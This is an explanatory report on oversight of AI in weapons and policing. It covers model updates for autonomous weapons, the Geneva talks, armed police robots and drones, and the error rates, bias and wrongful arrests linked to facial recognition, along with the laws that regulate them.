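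Some people argue that a weapon's model needs to keep learning on the battlefield. An enemy who finds a weakness in a frozen model can exploit it until the next update, and a drone without a radio link cannot receive an update in flight. How much this matters depends on how quickly each side adapts. Suppose the enemy introduces a new type of jamming every three days, and engineers need two days to collect recordings, retrain the model, test it and send it out. The weapon's software is up to date only a third of the time. If the engineers need only six hours, it is up to date about 92% of the time.

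But by the same arithmetic, faster updates from the ground can give an army most of the benefit, with a person still deciding which version to release. The American armed forces seem to be putting much of their effort into this kind of adaptation. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the planned command's mission is to work with industry to build unmanned weapons quickly and "operationalize adaptation", which does not commit it to weapons that retrain themselves.

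Updates made on the ground do not help when conditions change several times in one flight, as they can for a jammer facing an unfamiliar radar, so the jammer may need to learn on board. The need for speed is a much weaker argument for a weapon that learns which people or vehicles to attack, because it seldom gets feedback on whether its choices were correct.

### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed these weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which also contains the ban on blinding lasers. The talks work by consensus, so one government can block a result. In 2023 the members asked a group of government experts to draft elements of an agreement, but did not decide whether it would be binding.

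Earlier drafts from the group would have prohibited autonomous weapons that armies cannot use within the law of armed conflict, and required human judgement and control suited to the context for the others. The word "control" has been an obstacle to agreement. The United States prefers "judgment", the term in its own directive, because a commander can exercise judgement when launching a weapon without being able to steer it afterwards.

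The group agreed on a text in September 2026, but the review conference of 16–20 November did not turn it into a treaty. Instead, as Mother Jones reported, the countries gave themselves two more years. During that time, each government will decide whether a weapon that has changed since its last review needs another review.

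## How are police systems limited and checked?

Police AI systems go through fewer official checks than weapons do. An American police department that buys a drone or face-matching software usually has no test range, and no outside body has to approve the tool as safe. If it later leads to a wrongful arrest, there is no safety board to investigate, as there is for air crashes. The main check before purchase is often a city council vote, and councils mostly discuss what the police may do with a tool rather than how often it makes mistakes.

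The law also gives police much less freedom to use force than soldiers. A soldier may attack an enemy fighter who is asleep, but an American police officer may use deadly force only against someone who appears to pose a serious threat to life or safety. The officer has to judge this from what that person is doing. Policing therefore has no equivalent to the list of permitted target types that can work for a weapon that attacks missile launchers.

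Suspects can also challenge the evidence in court. This makes some police errors easier to find than military ones, and lawsuits have revealed many wrongful arrests. But an error that leads only to a short street stop usually leaves no public record.

### Armed robots

In July 2016 a sniper in Dallas killed five police officers and then took cover in a building. Police sent in a robot carrying explosives and detonated them, which made Dallas the first department to kill a suspect with a robot, as Har and Lauer report in *San Francisco police approved to deploy ‘killer robots’* (2022). The robot had no autonomy, since officers chose the target, steered the robot by remote control and set off the charge.

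In November 2022 San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8–3 to let police use remote-controlled robots armed with explosives when lives were at risk and there was no alternative. After protests, the board reversed its decision a week later and banned police from using robots for deadly force.

The main argument for arming a robot is that it keeps officers out of the line of fire, but this also removes one of the usual justifications for shooting. An operator in another building is in no danger, so cannot claim self-defence and can justify force only by the danger to other people. The operator can also wait more often than an officer facing a gunman. The Policing Project, which studies how to regulate the police, adds that officers may use force more readily against someone they see on a screen, that weapons can misfire and that hackers could take control of them. It also warns supporters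 of armed robots that an accident could turn the public against unarmed ones, such as those used for search and rescue.

Few American laws deal with the subject. Many lawmakers and residents are only now realising this, according to Guariglia (2026), in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do*, published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. In June 2026, EFF called San Francisco's ban inadequate and asked for rules that would:

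- cover both drones and ground robots
- forbid pepper spray, rubber bullets, Tasers and deliberate collisions as well as deadly force
- stop cities and states from buying armed machines
- prevent general-purpose drones and robots from harming people.

EFF was concerned by a recent statement from the chief executive of Skydio, a large supplier of police drones, that it was "misguided" for the company to ban customers from arming them. The chief executive was answering a question about the military, but EFF pointed out that company policy may also be all that stops police from arming the same drones. EFF was also concerned by another company's recent plans. Campus Guardian Angel intended to hold trials in schools in Georgia and Florida of drones that would crash into an attacker or fire irritants.

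Atlanta's H.A.L.T. (Human Authority over Lethal Technology) Act prohibits the city from buying or accepting weaponised AI systems and autonomous weapons, according to WSB-TV's *As AI in policing grows more powerful, Atlanta leaders debate* (2026). Its sponsor, council member Liliana Bakhtiari, says it also covers drones that fire Tasers. Atlanta's police have no autonomous tools that can kill, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *‘Robots with guns’* (2026), but Bakhtiari expects military technology to reach city police. Ritchie reports in *Atlanta City Council halts 'robots with guns,' endorses Starbucks boycott* (2026) that the council debated the act on 19 October 2026 and that armed robots are now prohibited in the city.

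Because the act focuses on AI, a narrow reading could still permit remote-controlled robots like the one in Dallas, which need no AI. This is the only way American police are known to have killed someone with a robot. A New York City bill would ban police from using armed robots, or using any robot in a way likely to injure someone, but its sponsor says it does not apply to drones, according to CBS News' *NYC Council member wants to ban NYPD from attempting to arm robots*.

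A bill in Congress, the De-escalation Drone Pilot Program Act of 2026, would do the opposite by setting up a trial of non-lethal drones for shootings and hostage situations. The Office of Senator Jim Justice argues that these drones would protect officers, hostages and the suspect. This is a reasonable hope, but EFF replies that nobody has shown that a small drone can stop a gunman. It also notes that companies demonstrate such drones on stationary mannequins, and that a gunman who shoots at a drone could hit people fleeing behind it.

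### What police drones do by themselves

The drone programme that St. Louis police presented in late 2026 automates little more than the flight. The drones travel by GPS from docking stations to the scene of an emergency call, and staff at police headquarters operate them. A caller and a dispatcher decide where the drone goes. According to KBIA's *St. Louis police first responder drones expected to fly by Friday*, the policy forbids weapons, and the department says it will not use the drones for routine surveillance. Face recognition would need a new policy. Officers may film a protest if they have a legitimate public-safety purpose, which leaves a lot to their judgement.

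San Francisco's proposed policy also forbids random surveillance and the tracking of activities that the First Amendment protects, such as peaceful protest. It allows drones for investigations, training, "community outreach" and "public safety response", a phrase that could cover most police work. The police may keep footage of public places for 30 days, or longer if it is part of an open investigation. In October 2026 the city's police commission sent the policy to labour negotiations without a warrant requirement, according to CalMatters' *Californians revolt against police drones after rapid adoption across state*. Lipton and Hussain (2026), in *EFF to San Francisco Police*, argue that the department had already expanded its drone use beyond its written policy.

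A ban on face recognition aboard a drone may not stop police from identifying the people the drone films. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) told KBIA that police could run stored video through face-matching software afterwards. To prevent this, a city also has to limit what police may do with the recordings.

The software may also begin to influence where drones go. Skydio's chief executive has described a future program that analyses incoming emergency calls and recommends sending a drone. If the program learned from incidents earlier drones found, it could develop the same feedback loop as predictive policing software.

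The best evidence for these drones is their speed. Police in St. Paul, Minnesota, say theirs can reach a scene five to seven minutes before officers. FOX 9's *St. Paul City Council blocks expansion of police drone program* describes a case in which an autistic child was struggling in a pond in a wooded area. The drone arrived two minutes before the first officers and guided one of them directly to the child. Two minutes can decide whether a child drowns, but we can't tell from one rescue how often a drone makes the difference.

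There is no evidence so far that drones reduce violence, though they might, for example by showing officers that a supposed gun is a phone. A February 2026 study from the University of California, Berkeley, found that drones can improve response times, but found no evidence that they reduce police shootings or overall use of force, or help solve more cases.

The privacy objection is also based on real cases. Sonoma County, California, began using drones in 2019 to enforce its property codes. The ACLU later found that officials had searched hundreds of private yards and homes without warrants or a published policy. The county settled a lawsuit in 2026 and agreed to get a warrant or consent before using drones for residential code inspections.

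The dispute is becoming more urgent. *Hundreds of Drone-as-First-Responder Programs Could Soon Be Launched Across the Country* (Lipton, 2026) reports that hundreds of American departments have completed a necessary step towards starting such programmes. St. Paul's council refused to authorise a grant application for more drones in the same week as the rescue. A fair way to settle such disputes would be to publish, for each type of call, how often the drone arrived first and whether this changed what officers did.

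### Why most alerts can be wrong

In live face matching, as with the launcher detector, raising the threshold reduces false alerts but makes the software miss more of the people the police want to find. The false positive rate is the share of people not on the watchlist whom the software flags, and the base rate is the share of passers-by who are on the watchlist.

Suppose a camera scans 50,000 people, five of whom are wanted. The software finds 80% of wanted people and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It will give 5 × 0.8 = 4 true alerts and 49,995 × 0.001, or about 50, false ones. Only 4 in 54 alerts, or 7%, are correct, even though the software is right about 99.9% of the people it scans. Most alerts are false mainly because wanted people are so rare among the passers-by, as launchers were among the vehicles.

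The 0.1% in this example is a realistic upper limit. British officials set it as the target when they tried live face matching at the port of Holyhead in November 2025. The software produced no false alerts among about 7,500 faces, according to Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK POC of live facial recognition*. By the rule of three, this supports a false alert rate below about 0.04%, which is better than the target.

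### What the official tests found

Essex Police use facial recognition software from the company Corsight. Britain's national measurement institute, the National Physical Laboratory, tested Corsight's software in its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026). The software found 89% of the people on the watchlist. It wrongly flagged 1 person in 5,700 with a watchlist of 18,000 photographs and 1 in 57,000 with a watchlist of 1,800, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*.

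The system did much worse in a street trial reported by Cambridge researchers, in which paid actors walked past Essex Police's cameras. At the same threshold as in NPL's test, it found 50.7% of the people it should have found, though it very rarely flagged the wrong person. Bad light and turned heads may explain part of the gap, and the trial may also have used a different version of the software.

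The table applies these results to the same 50,000 people, with five wanted people present each time.

| Performance | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 4 | 50 | 7% |
| NPL test, watchlist of 18,000 | 4.5 | 9 | 34% |
| NPL test, watchlist of 1,800 | 4.5 | 0.9 | 84% |
| Watchlist of 1,800, with 50.7% found | 2.5 | 0.9 | 74% |

The shorter watchlist gives fewer false alerts because the software compares each passer-by with fewer photographs. But the table assumes that the shorter list still includes all five wanted people who walk past. If the police removed 90% of the names at random, true and false alerts would both fall by 90% on average, and the share of correct alerts would still be 34%. A shorter list improves this share only if the police keep the people who are most likely to walk past.

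In a London trial, fixed facial recognition cameras in Croydon scanned 470,000 faces between October 2025 and March 2026. The Metropolitan Police made 173 arrests and recorded one false alert, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*. A false alert rate of 0.1% would have produced about 470. In another trial, London's rail police spent £320,000 to scan more than 500,000 faces. The system made one false match and led directly to no arrests, as Liang reports in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026). The difference in arrests probably has a lot to do with who was on the watchlists and where those people go. More than 60% of the people arrested in Croydon had committed their offences there.

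The police's strongest evidence comes from Croydon. The people arrested there included suspects in kidnaps and rapes, and recorded crime in the area was 10.5% lower than a year earlier. The drop in crime is weaker evidence than the arrests, because comparing two years can't separate the effect of the cameras from other changes. The police also counted their own false alerts, and nobody knows how many wanted people walked past the cameras unnoticed.

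Policing Insight, a policing news site, argues that people make far more mistakes than software at similar tasks. It cites tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in which the 16 best algorithms each missed fewer than 1% of the people they should have found, with false positives held at 0.3%. These results are good evidence for using the best software, but weaker evidence for the software a particular police force owns.

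British police forces use a database of stored photographs to search for a face from a crime scene. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), by the National Physical Laboratory, examined the database's search algorithm. At a lower threshold setting, the rate of false positives varied greatly between groups. The figures below come from a news report in the AI Incident Database and are converted to wrong results per 1,000 searches for people who are not in the police database.

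| Group | Searches that return the wrong person, per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| White people | 0.4 |
| Asian people | 40 |
| Black people | 55 |
| Black men | 4 |
| Black women | 99 |

A single average would have hidden most of this, just as a target detector's overall score can hide its failures in snow. Raising the threshold reduces the bias but also the number of leads. Police chiefs raised it after they learned of the problem in 2024, and the share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. They reversed the change a month later after police forces complained. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* covers their lobbying. Some of the lost matches would have been wrong, so the fall does not measure how many useful leads police lost.

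### From a match to a wrongful arrest

A search of stored photographs is especially prone to false matches because it can cover so many people. NPL's Corsight results imply roughly one false match per 100 million comparisons between two faces. At that rate, a search of a billion photographs would wrongly match the suspect to about ten strangers. Raising the similarity threshold for a match would remove some of them, but might also remove the suspect.

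Facial recognition software searches for the people who look most like the suspect, so a detective should expect a strong resemblance even if the match is wrong. Simply comparing the two faces is therefore a poor check, and automation bias can make the resemblance seem more convincing. A useful check needs evidence that the software did not use, such as an alibi, a bank record or a tattoo.

The case of Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman, shows why such a check can matter. After bank thefts in and around Fargo, North Dakota, Fargo police ran a photograph from a fake identity card through Clearview AI, a service that searches billions of photographs from the internet. The search returned Lipps as a possible match. According to the lawsuit Lipps filed in September 2026, police in neighbouring West Fargo saw the same match and decided not to seek charges because nothing else supported it. Fargo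 police, however, obtained a warrant.

US marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint on 14 July 2025, and prosecutors dropped the charges 163 days later, on 24 December. The details come from *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*, an article on the entertainment site Attack of the Fanboy that draws on Fox News. The complaint alleges that financial records would have placed Lipps in Tennessee during the thefts, and that Lipps has a neck tattoo that the thief did not have. The city admitted in March 2026 that its investigation had contained errors.

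Kylese Perryman's tattoos should also have ruled him out when police in Minnesota arrested him in 2021 for a robbery and carjacking, because the suspect on the surveillance video had none. He spent five days in jail and 30 under home monitoring, according to CBS News' *Bloomington settles lawsuit with man wrongfully arrested due to facial recognition technology*. Perryman alleged in his lawsuit that investigators had held no line-up and had not asked the eyewitnesses to confirm the facial recognition match. The city of Bloomington settled and agreed to change how it alerts other agencies about a suspect.

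According to McConvey (2026), police in Jacksonville, Florida, wrongfully arrested people after treating possible facial recognition matches as probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest (*With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*).

Clare Garvie of the Policing Project counts at least 16 known cases in which a face match led to a wrongful arrest. There may be more, since the ACLU says some officers deliberately avoid recording that they used the software. Nobody knows how many searches American police make, so the count can't be used to calculate an error rate. The known cases show that a better algorithm would not be enough to prevent wrongful arrests. It would produce fewer wrong matches, but the remaining ones would look even more like the suspect, and officers might trust them more.

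### Does an updated model need a new test?

California's 2021 law on military equipment gives the public a say before police use certain tools. A department must list the equipment and get its governing body's approval for a policy on using it. That body must then review the policy every year. The law covers drones, ground robots, armoured vehicles and assault rifles, but it does not list face-matching software. The law led to San Francisco's vote on armed robots.

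The law requires police to get new approval to use equipment for a purpose or in a manner that the governing body has not approved. An update that lets a drone follow people by itself could count as a new manner of use, but one that makes an existing function less reliable probably would not. The law does not require a technical test in either case, so a council could approve a drone every year without learning how often its software fails.

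Atlanta has considered a broader system that would sort surveillance tools into three tiers. Licence-plate readers would need an impact report, a policy and a public review, while face recognition would also need a vote by the full council, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Atlanta City Council discusses new oversight for surveillance technology*. The police chief defended the existing tools, saying that licence-plate readers had played a part in more than 62% of the year's homicide arrests. That figure does not show how many of those arrests police would have made without the readers. The system would also need a rule for software changes, because a vendor's update could add face recognition to an approved camera.

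The European Union's AI Act has stricter rules and explicitly covers updates. Since February 2025, it has prohibited police from using live face recognition in public places, except to find certain victims and missing people, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or locate suspects in serious crimes listed in the Act. Even then, a country must pass its own law to allow it, and a court or independent authority must normally approve each use in advance.

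Many other police tools, including face matching on stored images, count as high-risk. Their providers must assess them against requirements for accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight before selling them. These rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. Police may not make a decision that has a harmful legal effect on someone based only on a face match on stored images, a rule that would have applied to a case like Lipps's.

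Under the Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects whether the system meets the requirements or alters its purpose. For a system that keeps learning in use, changes that the provider described in advance do not count as substantial. This resembles approving a flight controller's learning rule and its limits once. It works if the provider can predict the effects of the changes, but a provider could avoid new assessments for years by describing them vaguely.

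The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a targeting program can be exempt from rules that cover a police force's photo search. If police use a military system for ordinary law enforcement, the Act applies to that use.

Britain relies more on testing and guidance than on a single law. In April 2026 the High Court ruled that the Metropolitan Police's live face matching did not breach human rights or privacy law. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) tests particular versions of the software, and police must consider whether their tools discriminate, even after buying them. But no British law seems to require that every new version be tested before police use it.

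The police database shows what can happen without such a rule. It received a new algorithm in 2021. In Home Office tests reported a year later, the new algorithm returned seven times as many correct matches but produced more false positives for women than for men. The ICO, the data regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told it about the bias until the week before. The APCC, which represents elected police commissioners, concluded that the police had used the tool without adequate safeguards.

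Leaving software unchanged keeps its test results valid, but the police then miss any later improvements. The database was still using version 5.5 of its algorithm, from 2020, when the vendor had reached version 5.9, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The Home Office has since bought a replacement that can run without significant differences between groups, according to its *Summary*, and had it independently tested before putting it into service.

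Settings should also be tested with the software that will use them. Essex Police said they would use a threshold of at least 0.6 to treat different groups fairly, but the campaign group Big Brother Watch pointed out that this figure came from a test of another company's algorithm. Two programs can give the same pair of faces very different scores, so a threshold that is safe for one may be a poor choice for the other. Essex later paused its deployments over possible problems with accuracy and bias. NPL's test of the force's software then found no statistically significant differences by sex or ethnicity.

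Guidance for officers is uneven. British police make more than 300,000 searches of stored photographs a year. Inspectors reported in November 2026 that investigators did not always look for other evidence before acting on a match. A match is not legally sufficient to identify someone, but about a third of officers in a Home Office survey were wrong or unsure about this. Nearly two-thirds could not recall any training on the subject in the past year, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*. Only 13% of eligible users took part in the survey, so the true shares may differ.

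The Home Office plans a law to govern police use of face recognition. The law could require a new test for every software version and every change of threshold, with separate results for each demographic group. These tests would be much easier to repeat than a weapon's flight tests, because the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) can run a new version on stored photographs. It has already used the same set to test two companies' software. The law would also need to require trials in the street, where the Essex system found far fewer people than the software did in the laboratory.
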